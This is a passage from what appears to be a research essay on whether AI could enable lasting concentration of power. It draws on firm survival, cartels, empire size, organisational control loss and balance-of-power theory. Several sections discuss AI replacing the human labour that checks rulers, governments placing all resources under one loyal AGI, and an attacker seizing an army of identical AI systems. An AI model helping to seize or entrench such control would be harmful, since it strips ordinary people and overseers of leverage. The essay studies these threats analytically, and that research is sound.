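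Labour gives people leverage inside a country as well, because soldiers can desert, officials can resign and workers can strike without crossing a border. Hadshar calls labour a valuable good that nobody can seize. She expects AI to remove the need for willing people in coups and any other large project, such as invading a country or running Amazon. She imagines an America that still holds elections, but where nobody has a job, candidates compete over handouts, and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. Voters might accept this because they are getting richer. Her argument depends on AI eventually replacing most or all human work, and she said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving.

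States that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil wealth was associated with authoritarian rule. He suggested that oil money lets governments tax lightly, buy support and pay for stronger security forces. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for growing reliance on oil or minerals to make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil income from foreign companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, a resource weakens the public when the state collects the revenue.

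In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this reasoning to AI, arguing that states and companies whose income comes from AI will have little incentive to invest in people, much as some oil states neglect their citizens. Norway is a counterexample to any simple version of the argument. It was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund, which suggests that institutions that exist before the money arrives may be able to keep it for public use.

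AI also differs from oil in one way that could help ordinary people and another that could weaken them. Oil earns large profits because it is scarce and someone owns the land above it. If many companies sell similar AI systems, competition could push prices close to cost, and most of the gain would go to users. But oil states still need people. Strikes by Iranian oil workers in 1978 cut off much of the Shah's income and helped bring him down. A ruler whose machines ran the oil fields and the police would not have been vulnerable to such strikes. Leaving or striking would still put some pressure on a ruler if ordinary people owned part of the AI or the land, energy and computers it needs, because they could then withdraw something other than labour.

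### Digital minds and settlements in space

Leaving would work differently for a digital mind, such as an AI system with interests of its own or a computer emulation of a human brain. A mind stored as data could easily move to another country within minutes, but only if whoever controlled its computer allowed it and another computer was available to run it. The owner could also keep a copy, which would be no freer than before, and so lose no worker. To protect such minds, a right of exit would have to cover copies and be enforced by someone outside the owner's control. Designers could also build minds that never wanted to leave. Users of online platforms face a milder version of this dependence on an owner, because they lose their contacts when they leave unless the services are interoperable.

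Space might offer an exit to people who can find no refuge on Earth. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman described settling the American frontier as a way of repeating the original exit from Europe. A group that left for another star could be very hard to bring back. A pursuer that left ten years later at the same speed would arrive ten years after the settlers, who would have had that time to prepare.

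Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution could use the same surveillance that would suppress revolt at home to stop people from leaving for space. A spacecraft also needs fuel, factories and a launch site, which are easier to guard than a long land border. Settlers could therefore escape a world government only if they left before it became dominant or it let them go. Even then, those who stayed would gain little bargaining power unless the government needed something the settlers took with them.

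## How long dominant firms stay on top

Companies face both rivalry and exit, because competitors can outdo them and customers can usually leave easily. If dominance fades by itself anywhere, it should fade in markets, and economists can test this against records of tens of thousands of companies.

A dominant firm is one so far ahead of its competitors that it can raise prices or neglect its customers for a while without losing many of them. Its dominance can end when it closes and sells its assets, when it loses its lead but stays in business, or when another company absorbs it. An absorbed firm's name disappears but its factories and staff carry on, and if the two companies merged by exchanging shares, its owners keep a stake in the business and sometimes control of it. Closing or losing the lead takes market power away from the people who held it, but absorption may leave them with more.

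### How often companies disappear

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, examined the sales records of 26,561 listed North American companies from 1950 to 2009, measuring each company's life from when it first reported sales to when it stopped. Half disappeared within about ten years, compared with 14 years for the post-war autocratic regimes that Geddes and colleagues studied. The yearly chance of disappearing hardly changed with age, so a company that had lasted forty years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one that had lasted ten.

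The estimated half-life depends on how one treats the nearly 7,000 companies that were still reporting sales at the end of the study period. Excluding them gives seven years, which is too short because the longest-lived companies are among them. Three methods that include them give between 10.5 and 12 years.

Few of these companies are known to have failed. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1 percent of the disappearances, bankruptcy for 4.5 percent and liquidation for 3.5 percent. Another 15 percent lost or gave up their stock-market listing, and 28 percent were classed only as "other". If bankruptcy and liquidation had been the only causes, the half-life would have been about 125 years. That probably overestimates how long companies last before failing, since some failing companies sell themselves before they run out of money. But the ten-year half-life mostly measures how quickly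 companies change hands or leave the stock market.

A constant hazard rate also fits the oldest companies badly. Daepp and colleagues calculate that at 10 percent a year, only about 4,500 of every 100 million companies would last a century and none would last two. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe are hundreds of years old, and the Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, founded in 578, did not go into liquidation until 2006. A minority of companies must therefore face a much lower risk of disappearing than the rest, and these exceptions matter more for lock-in than the average does.

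### Whether leaders keep their lead

Most listed companies never dominate a market, so their death rate is weak evidence of how long leaders last. Economists have long disagreed about that question. Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), described capitalism as a process of "creative destruction", in which new products and methods keep ruining the companies that grew rich on the old ones. On this view a monopoly's profits are temporary, partly because they attract the innovators who will end them. The business historian Alfred Chandler, in *Scale and Scope* (1990), found instead that companies which invested early in large-scale production, distribution and management often led their industries for decades. Dennis Mueller's *Profits in the Long Run* (1986) gave Chandler's view some support. Mueller followed about 600 large American manufacturers from 1950 to 1972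 and found that unusually high profits shrank over time but did not disappear.

The two sides of the debate over whether market leadership lasts had no agreed measure of a long time. Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, pointed out that a leader that stays in front for twenty years looks durable to one school and short-lived to the other. He proposed comparing leaders with a benchmark in which market shares move at random and the size of a lead neither helps nor hurts the leader. Even in this benchmark, leaders would stay in front for a surprisingly long time, because closing a lead that arose by chance takes a lot of luck.

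Sutton tested this on 45 Japanese industries over about 23 years from the mid-1970s. Mergers among leading Japanese companies were rare, so a change of leader nearly always meant that a rival had overtaken the old one. He simulated many possible histories for each industry by drawing at random from its yearly changes in market share, which he adjusted because large firms' shares swing by more points than small firms' shares. Over 15 years, the simulations predicted that the second-largest firm would overtake the leader in 14.7 industries, with a 95 percent range of 9.4 to 18.9. This happened in 11 industries. Nine of the changes came in the first five years and only two in the next ten, for which the simulations predicted six or seven.

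The shortfall is small and within the range expected from chance. But when Sutton repeated the test from three other starting years, two of the four results fell outside that range, with leaders lasting longer than chance predicted. No newcomer overtook the leader in any of the 45 industries. He cautiously concluded that leads last somewhat longer than they would by luck alone, for reasons that differ between industries.

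A slight tendency for a firm's lead to grow makes a large difference over long periods. Suppose the lead is five times the size of its typical yearly change. If the lead changes purely at random, a rival has about a 20 percent chance of catching up within 15 years and a 62 percent chance within a century, and the rival is certain to catch up eventually. If the lead also grows by an average of a tenth of a typical yearly change each year, the rival has only a 37 percent chance of ever catching up. Both calculations assume that conditions never change, which is rare in markets.

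### Leads lost to new technology

Innovation unseats a leading firm when the leader cannot or does not imitate it in time. In Japan's cash register industry, electronic machines replaced electromechanical ones and were then replaced by computer networks covering whole stores. Sutton found that market shares swung widely as one company after another gained a technical advantage. Margarine makers constantly launched new varieties, but their shares barely moved because rivals copied every success at once. In the 1980s the brewer Asahi rose from fourth to second place in its industry after introducing a "dry" beer that its competitors were slow to copy.

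Nokia had been the largest seller of mobile phones since 1998 and sold nearly four in ten of the world's phones in 2007, when Apple introduced the iPhone. It was good at making many models of reliable hardware cheaply, but buyers soon came to care more about touchscreens and the range of apps, and Nokia was too slow to adapt. Other companies wrote apps mainly for Apple's software and Google's Android. Nokia abandoned its own smartphone software in 2011, lost its lead to Samsung in 2012, and sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014.

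In the terms used above, Nokia lost its lead but survived as a maker of network equipment, and another company absorbed its phone division. Rivals ended Nokia's dominance within about five years, without help from a regulator. But Apple's software and Android have since run nearly all the world's smartphones. Schumpeter's process replaced one dominant company with two, which have stayed dominant for more than a decade.

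### Cartels and antitrust law

Several companies can also act together as one dominant firm by forming a cartel to fix prices or divide up customers. In the usual theory, a cartel holds only while its members care enough about future profits. If *n* companies share a monopoly profit equally every year, one that secretly undercuts the rest could take the whole profit for a year, but the cartel would then collapse and nobody would earn anything extra. If each company values next year's profit at a fraction *d* of this year's, cooperation pays as long as *d* is at least 1 − 1/*n*. This threshold is one-half for two members and nine-tenths for ten, so large cartels should be harder to keep together.

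Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed many earlier studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, although many collapsed within a year and some lasted for decades. Cheating ended fewer cartels than cartel theory suggests. More often, new producers entered the market or members could not agree on how to share it when conditions changed.

In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had found guilty since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. Antitrust action ended almost 80 percent of them. About a sixth broke up before authorities acted, because members cheated or outsiders grew. The vitamin B6 cartel, for example, gave up after Chinese producers raised their share of the world market from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent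 in 1993.

The 80 percent figure overstates the law's importance, since the sample leaves out every cartel that fell apart without the authorities noticing. Competition also helped law enforcement. The French company Rhône-Poulenc confessed to fixing the price of methionine, a feed additive, in return for a lighter sentence in another case. Monsanto had refused to join that cartel and had already made it nearly useless. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention a second cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market.

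An FBI investigation broke up the cartel in lysine, another feed additive, in 1995. Mark Whitacre, an executive at the American company Archer Daniels Midland, had secretly cooperated with the FBI. Courts convicted the companies and some of their senior managers. The case led American and European authorities to pursue international cartels much harder, and Levenstein and Suslow found that a cartel's chance of ending in any given year rose significantly afterwards. But the law had not stopped companies from forming cartels. The US Department of Justice prosecuted more than 500 between 1961 and 2013, according to *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015).

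Breaking up a dominant company does not necessarily weaken its owners. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil, which had once refined about 90 percent of America's oil and still refined more than 60 percent. Its shareholders received shares in all 34 successor companies, and John D. Rockefeller, the largest shareholder, grew richer as their prices rose. Two of the largest successors, Exxon and Mobil, merged in 1999.

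### A century of rising concentration

The largest firms' share of the economy can grow even as the firms at the top change. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, used a century of records on the sizes of American businesses and found that the largest ones had steadily increased their share of the economy. The rise was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. It appears in assets, sales and net income, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *A timeline of US big business* (2024). The top 1 percent of corporations held about 70 percent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97 percent by the late 2010s.

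These figures don't show whether the same companies stayed at the top, because the combined share of the top 1 percent could rise even if its members changed every decade. Concentration grew most in industries with high fixed costs and a lot of technology, which suggests economies of scale. Those industries also increased their output faster, so customers may have gained from the concentration. But a company that displaces a leader now takes over a larger position than earlier leaders held, so economic power can become more concentrated even with the turnover that Schumpeter described.

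### Turnover among AI developers

The lead in frontier AI changes hands much faster than it did in Japanese industry. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests of language models into a single Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that, by Epoch's count, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took first place, and the middle of 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and the second-longest, after GPT-4's, was just over three months, by OpenAI's o1.

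In November 2026, a report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* apparently put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top. Epoch had changed its statistical method earlier that month, so later changes of lead may not be strictly comparable with the earlier 17.

The count measures how long each model leads, which is narrower than market leadership because a company that beats its own previous model keeps the lead. Each new leader also improves on the last by less than before, which makes leads easier to lose. Customers do not change suppliers every seven weeks, and a company can earn a great deal from the second-best model. The short tenures are still good evidence that rivals can currently match an advance quickly. Openly downloadable models have also trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

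The contest also takes place within a small group. Although the leading company has changed often, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Staying in the group has become very expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about ninety times the 2023 rate. A newcomer with a better idea but without that much money would find it hard to reach the top.

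Leads last longer among companies that supply AI developers. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of those chips. Nvidia has dominated the design of AI chips since the early 2010s, helped by software that programmers would have to replace if they switched to another chip. Amazon has led cloud computing since it launched its cloud business in 2006, and with Microsoft and Google it held about three-fifths of the market in 2025. Chip factories cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build, so a rival manufacturer cannot catch up in a few months, as a rival model developer can.

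These positions are not completely safe. Google has designed its own AI chips, called TPUs, for more than a decade, and Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps to produce them, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026. But Google is already one of the three largest cloud companies, so its success against Nvidia would spread power over chips without adding a new company to the dominant group. Control of the machines that run AI models can therefore change much more slowly than the seven-week leads among the models suggest.

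### The state above the firms

Every company in these studies operated under a government that protected its competitors. A dominant firm can lower its prices, buy up challengers or refuse to license its technology. Levenstein and Suslow found that 36 percent of the cartels they studied used methods like these to keep others out. But a firm cannot lawfully burn down a rival's factory or arrest its staff. When Powerpipe, a Swedish maker of heating pipes, refused to cooperate with a European cartel, the cartel's members allegedly lured away its managers and interfered with its contracts. Powerpipe complained to the European Commission, which punished them. A challenger to a dominant state would have no similar authority to complain to and could only hope for help from other states.

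The chartered trading companies were a partial exception, because their governments gave them armies and legal monopolies. The Dutch East India Company lasted from 1602 to 1799, and the English East India Company, founded in 1600, came to rule much of India. Both lasted far longer than the typical listed company, though they are not a fair sample because each started with a large advantage. The state took away the English company's power, which commercial rivals had not been able to do. Parliament ended its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its remaining monopoly in 1833, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858.

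Governments also keep dominant firms in place through patents, tariffs, licences and rescues. Without this help some leads would have been shorter, so market records do not always exaggerate how quickly dominance fades. A state faces some pressures that a firm does not, such as elections and revolts. But it can tax its people instead of having to win customers, and other states cannot buy it out. The growing cost of running a large organisation can hold back both firms and states, but it may not limit a ruler who can cover the losses by force.

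AI could also weaken the state's power over firms. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the economist Carvalho (2025), describes an extreme case in which governments, competing with one another and desperate for growth, exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies then buy up much of the economy and become partners of the security services. By withholding systems that others depend on, they could harm a business they disliked or bring a whole country to a halt. Carvalho presents this as unlikely. It would require leading AI companies to have lasting protection from competition, which depends on how cheaply others can catch up.

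## Why large organisations lose control, and what AI changes

A government that ruled the whole world would need a larger organisation than any in history. Organisations tend to have diseconomies of scale, which are problems that grow faster than the organisation and so limit its size. Messages take time to arrive, orders change as they pass down the ranks, officials pursue their own ends, the centre lacks local knowledge, and a larger population disagrees about more things. While these problems remain severe, the world will tend to stay divided even if nobody tries to keep it that way. Some writers think AI will remove most of these problems.

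### Orders passed down a hierarchy

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that firms stop growing mainly because their leaders lose control. He cited experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who passed stories and drawings along chains of people. In one chain, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's sketch, and an owl turned into a recognisable cat. Williamson thought reports going up a hierarchy and instructions coming down it are distorted in the same way.

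Williamson measured control by the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If *a* is the same at every step down the hierarchy, the fraction that survives *k* steps is *a*^*k*. At 90 percent a step, four steps leave 66 percent and eight leave 43 percent. At 99 percent, four steps leave 96 percent and eight leave 92 percent. Williamson stressed that some control is lost even if every subordinate wants what the boss wants, and more is lost if they don't.

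A firm therefore has to weigh extra workers against weaker control. Suppose each manager supervises ten people and earns twice as much as each of them. A worker earns 1 and, if perfectly directed, produces goods worth 2 after the cost of materials. If *a* is 90 percent, a firm with four steps has 10,000 workers, who produce 13,122. Wages, including managers' pay, total 12,496, so the profit is 626. With three steps, the profit is only 210. With five, 100,000 workers produce 118,098 but wages are 124,992, so the firm loses money. The most profitable size is therefore 10,000 workers. If *a* rises to 96 percent, the most profitable firm has eleven steps and 100 billion workers, more than the world's population. The example ignores the fall in prices when a firm sells more, but it shows that small gains in accuracy can greatly raise the limit on a firm's size.

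Control may also decay over time, as van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) argue in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. In their simulation, a boss's questions are limited by what she already knows. A slightly misleading answer makes her next questions and orders slightly worse, which makes the next answers worse too. Over 100 rounds, control collapsed suddenly and permanently in eight of ten runs, even though the subordinate was honest and obedient. The other two runs also collapsed when the simulation was extended. The result depends on the assumption that bad questions make answers more than proportionally worse. With a proportional effect, control fluctuated but never collapsed. A real manager can also stop this decline by visiting the factory or ordering an independent audit.

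Most large organisations also contain people who do not want what the boss wants. The English East India Company's officials in Bengal traded on their own account, and some went home rich while the company had to ask the government for a loan in 1772. Robin Hanson's *Whence Scale Diseconomies?* lists four handicaps of large firms that Williamson identified in later work. Employees struggle to see the purpose of the firm's work or how their own small part matters. Senior managers are less accountable to lower-ranking staff and shareholders. Large firms cannot offer strong bonuses without threatening senior managers or rewarding the wrong behaviour. Information gets distorted as it passes between layers of management. If everyone were perfectly devoted to the firm, only the distortion would remain.

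### Distance and the size of empires

States have faced similar problems over long distances. In *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978), the political scientist Rein Taagepera measured the areas of the world's largest states since 3000 BC, mostly from historical atlases. His figures for some of the largest at their peak are:

| Empire | Approximate peak | Area (million km²) |
|---|---|---|
| Achaemenid Persia | 500 BC | 5.5 |
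| Han China | AD 100 | 6.5 |
| Baghdad Caliphate | 750 | 11 |
| Mongol | 1309 | 24 |
| Spanish | 1800 | 14 |
| Russian | 1905 | 23 |
| British | 1920 | 34 |

Between 2850 and 700 BC, no state exceeded 1.3 million km². A roughly circular state of that size extends about 650 km from its centre. A mounted messenger without relays covered at most 100 km a day, so Taagepera inferred that central control weakened once messages took more than about a week to arrive.

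Persia reached roughly twice as far. Its relay stations made messages faster, but Taagepera thinks it had also learned to delegate power that the king could take back. Earlier governors had tended to become independent princes unless the centre watched them closely. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, adds that China later divided provincial authority among three officials who watched one another, and that rulers often rotated their officials.

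The later growth of empires fits the theory about message speed less well. The Mongols ruled 24 million km² using horses. Europeans built overseas empires after 1600 because they conquered other peoples faster than those peoples could acquire European technology. Long-distance messages sped up little until the telegraph, which cut worldwide communication from months to hours. The British Empire then became the largest ever, but it broke up within decades of its peak. Faster messages may make larger empires possible, but they did not hold the British Empire together.

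Taagepera also calculated an "effective number" of states, which counts large states more heavily than small ones. It is the square of the world's land area divided by the sum of the squares of each state's area, so two states that each held half the land would give an effective number of two. The number fell from perhaps a million before the first states to nine in 1925, then rose to 24 by 1995. If the long trend continued, there would be a single world state around the year 4000, though he warns that this extrapolation is not a prediction.

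Larger empires do not appear to have lasted longer than smaller ones. Taagepera measured how long each empire kept more than half of its stable maximum area. The median for 78 large states that had since fallen below that level was 130 years, with no trend over five millennia. Sixteen lasted 300 years or more, and states that grew slowly tended to last a little longer. A constant hazard rate of about 0.5 percent a year would produce the same median. That is a tenth of the rate for post-war autocratic regimes, but the two rates measure different things, because an empire could change its rulers many times without losing territory.

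The data have gaps. *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) criticises Taagepera for relying on 1970s research that summarised still older work. When Peter Turchin and colleagues checked newer atlases for a 2006 article, they added eight empires to his list, including the Gupta and Maratha empires in India. The omissions are unlikely to change the broad trend towards larger empires, but they could change the median duration.

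### One government for many kinds of people

A state can also become too large for its people to agree on how to run it. Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore modelled this problem in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). A larger country shares the cost of its courts, army and roads among more taxpayers. But everyone in a country lives under the same laws and foreign policy, which suit the average resident less well when the population is more varied. In the model, the best size balances the lower cost per taxpayer against this poorer fit.

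Suppose people are spread evenly along a line according to the policies they prefer, and each country's government sits in the middle of its stretch. A government costs $100 billion a year whatever the population, so in a country of *s* million people, each person pays $100,000/*s*. Unsuitable policies cost each resident $40 a year for every million people between that resident and the government. The average resident has *s*/4 million people in between, and so loses $10*s*. The best size is 100 million people, where the two costs add up to $2,000 per person, compared with $2,500 at either 50 million or 200 million.

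People at the border have twice as many compatriots between them and the government as the average resident does, so in the example they would prefer a country of about 71 million. The model therefore predicts that democracies will split into more countries than is efficient unless they compensate people near the border. It also predicts that democratisation leads to secessions, because an autocrat can hold together a country that many residents would vote to leave.

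War and trade also change the balance. *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration* (Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg) argues that a small country can prosper under free trade because its firms can sell abroad, while trade barriers favour countries with large home markets. *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore) predicts that countries will break up when war becomes less likely, because a large shared army is then worth less. Membership of the United Nations rose from 51 in 1946 to 193 in 2012, as trade expanded and the colonial empires and the Soviet Union broke up.

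*The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2012) reviews evidence that fits the theory. Governments of smaller countries spend a larger share of national income, and size helps economic performance most in countries that trade little. Colonial borders in Africa split many ethnic groups, and those groups have suffered longer and more destructive civil wars. But Spolaore cautions that researchers have only imperfect measures of how much people's preferences differ. Government also affects those preferences. In the Low Countries, differences between Protestants and Catholics once shaped borders, but differences between Dutch and French speakers now matter more. James Madison argued in 1787 that variety can also protect people, because a majority in a larger and more varied republic would find it harder to impose its will on a minority.

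AI could make the best size for a country smaller or larger. If it cut the cost of running a government from $100 billion to $25 billion, the best size in the example would fall to 50 million people. If it tailored schools and other services so well that the cost of distance fell from $40 to $10, the best size would rise to 200 million. But a country can have only one foreign policy and one criminal law, so tailoring can remove only part of the disagreement.

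### Firms and states staffed by copies

The best-known argument that AI will remove the limits on the size of organisations is *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), by the computer engineer Wei Dai. It starts from the advantages that already push firms to grow. Larger firms can spread fixed costs, and their products may become more useful as more people use them. Two monopolies that deal with each other can also gain by merging. Suppose a product costs 2 to make, and buyers take 10 − *p* units at price *p*. If one monopoly makes it and another sells it, each adds a profit margin, so the final price is 8 and together they earn 12. A merged firm would charge 6 and earn 16, so its customers would gain as well.

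Firms made of people stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than headcount. Dai thinks a firm whose AGI workers all tried to do what its chief executive wanted would avoid almost all of these costs. It would have no office politics, no need to check for cheating, and no bargaining between departments that hide what they know. Judging by output alone, he sees no reason why copies of one AGI should not run the whole economy. He suggests that some governments may notice this, nationalise all their productive resources, and put them under one AGI loyal to a leader or a small group. Countries that refused to do the same might then fall behind.

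Other writers emphasise copying rather than loyalty. *AGIs as collectives*, a post on AI strategy, notes that there would be strong incentives to copy a capable system many times and let the copies share what they learn. The AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel develops the idea in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). A firm today cannot duplicate its best engineer, but an automated firm could duplicate a whole successful team, including its unwritten know-how. He imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with enough computing power to follow every part of the company in detail.

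Dai's argument is about losses that arise because people want different things, whereas the losses in Williamson's model remain even when everyone wants the same thing. Software can help with those too, since a computer can send an exact copy of an instruction to a million recipients at once, with no layers in between. Reports are harder to send up unchanged, because no single mind can attend to everything a million workers notice. Someone has to summarise them, which loses some of the information.

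### How well groups of AI agents work together

Experiments with AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks, suggest that coordination still causes problems even when the agents have no rival interests. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 180 configurations. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinating agent did 81 percent better than one agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse. Compared with a single agent whose work no one checked, errors spread about four times as far under a coordinator and 17 times as far when agents worked separately.

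The software company Cursor described a similar problem in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). When agents of equal rank claimed tasks through a shared file, twenty of them got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for one another. They also avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then made some agents planners and others workers, and hundreds of them wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. The improvement came from adding a hierarchy, which is also what causes control loss among people.

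Copies can also duplicate one another's work. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of its Claude model write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. As he reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), the copies produced 100,000 lines of working code for about $20,000. But when they tried to compile the Linux operating system, they all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini got them working in parallel again by using an existing compiler to find different bugs for each to fix.

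These experiments used models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer models may coordinate better. They also involved software projects and test questions, which are much simpler to coordinate than a national economy. Still, agents that shared a goal could produce a great deal together once someone had put effort into dividing the work well.

### Limits that loyalty would leave in place

Perfect loyalty would end corruption and shirking inside an organisation and remove the need for most of the supervision that keeps them in check. Loyalty alone would not fix slow messages, garbled reports or missing local knowledge, which are also administrative problems but depend on how well the organisation gathers, moves and uses information. Disagreement among citizens is a political problem, and it would persist even if every official were loyal.

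In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner holds all the knowledge an economy uses, because much of it concerns particular times and places, such as which machine stands idle or which customer will wait. Prices let people use one another's knowledge without sharing it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. AI weakens this argument, because a copy of the central system could work in every factory and report what it saw. But some of the knowledge does not exist until people choose between real products or rival firms try different methods. A planner could run such experiments within one organisation, but it would have to tolerate failures and keep funding projects it disagreed with. If AI systems did most of the work, the economy the planner had to understand would also become more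 complicated.

Computing constraints limit how much the centre can follow. Suppose a million agents each write a 1,000-word report every day. At $1 per million tokens, the units of text that a language model reads, reading all billion words would cost only about $1,300 a day. But a model that could process a million tokens at once would cover less than a thousandth of the reports at a time, so it would have to rely on summaries or on many copies that each read a part. Direct contact between all the agents would be harder still, since ten agents form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500. Cheaper computing would raise these limits but not remove them.

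Distance would matter little on Earth but a great deal beyond it. Light travels from the Sun to Neptune in about four hours, so messages could reach any planet in well under the week that limited the earliest empires. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four years away at the speed of light. A ruler could send loyal copies there with instructions for many circumstances, as Persia sent out governors, but could not correct them quickly. Delays would also seem longer to faster minds. A message that takes a fifth of a second to go round the world and back would seem to take more than two days to a mind running a million times faster than a human one.

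Copies of an AI would diverge if they kept learning. One that had run a port for ten years would know things that one running a hospital did not, and its judgement might have changed too. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes regular resets, which would limit this drift. But they would also erase what each copy had learned on the job unless the institution could separate knowledge from values, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. An organisation may therefore have to choose between expertise and predictability in its copies.

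Copies that did stay identical would tend to fail together. If each of 1,000 human officers had an independent 1 percent chance of obeying a forged order, about ten would obey it. If 1,000 identical systems received the same order and shared a single 1 percent chance of obeying, there would be a 99 percent chance that none obeyed and a 1 percent chance that all did. The average number of failures is the same, but the organisation using identical systems could lose control of its whole army at once. This might give rivals an opening, although an attacker who seized the army could become a new permanent ruler. Using several different systems would reduce the risk but make coordination harder.

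In *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, Hanson warned that people who know little about large organisations find these costs hard to imagine, and suggested this is one reason governments are often too large. His later book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulated human brains in which copies of the same person cooperate unusually well, yet many firms still compete. Hanson's warning applies more strongly to organisations made of AI, since nobody has run one on the scale of a state, and any forecast would miss costs that appear only at that scale.

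Even if its machines were completely loyal, a government that needs its people's consent would still face the trade-off Alesina and Spolaore describe between the savings from size and the disagreement within a larger population. A ruler who did not need the people's taxes, labour or votes could ignore their disagreement and consider only the savings. Spolaore notes that if only economies of scale mattered, one world government would be the most efficient arrangement.

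## Whether rivals unite against a would-be hegemon

Even if AI removed the internal costs that limit an organisation's size, a ruler trying to take over the world would still face other powers. Many international relations scholars expect those powers to stop him because each fears for its own survival, even if none sets out to protect the others.

### How a balance forms by itself

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave balance-of-power theory its best-known form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No authority above states protects them, so each has to protect itself. When one becomes much stronger than the rest, the others fear that it will dominate them, and they respond by balancing, which means arming or forming alliances to stop it. Arming can include copying the leader's weapons, taxes and methods of government. A balance can form even if every state hopes to dominate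 the others, because their resistance to one another keeps any of them from succeeding.

Waltz expected rivals to unite against a would-be hegemon wherever independent states compete. He relied mainly on European history, in which, according to a 2019 Oxford University Press summary, bids for long-term domination had repeatedly failed for a thousand years.

*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) describes two refinements of balance-of-power theory. The first predicts that a rising power's neighbours will resist more than distant states, because they are the most likely victims and can fight from their own defences. The second predicts that strong states will resist more than weak ones, whose help would make little difference. The theory can therefore hold even if some states stay out, as long as enough others fight.

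### Why states leave the fighting to others

Suppose four states, A, B, C and D, have strengths of 40, 25, 20 and 15, and the stronger side always wins a war. B, C and D together have 60, enough to stop A, but B and C can stop it without D because they have 45. If fighting costs each participant 5, D does best by staying out. It keeps its 15 while B falls to 20 and C to 15. C can't safely stay out, because B and D together only match A's 40, and if D also stays out, B faces A alone and loses.

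A can also offer D a share of the spoils. Together they have 55 against 45. Suppose they conquer B, D takes 10 of its 25, and they lose nothing in the war. D grows from 15 to 25, but A grows to 55, more than C and D combined, so no alliance would be strong enough to protect D. D may accept the offer anyway, because if it refuses, A can approach C instead, and together they would have 60 against 40.

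Scholars call D's first choice buck-passing and its second bandwagoning. Both arise because stopping A benefits every other state, including those that contribute nothing, so each has a reason to contribute too little. Kaufman and colleagues add that states are often unsure which rival is the real threat. Several may be seeking dominance at once, and an alliance against one can help another. Arming is also difficult because reforms that would strengthen a state usually take money or privileges from powerful people inside it.

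### The record outside modern Europe

Kaufman and colleagues edited eight case studies of premodern or non-European systems to test whether balance-of-power theory works in places it was not designed to explain. The cases include the Assyrian Empire and its neighbours, the Greek city-states facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas before and after the Spanish conquest, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The editors write that the outcome "over and over again" was hegemony. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) reported the same research in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* and rejected any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance.

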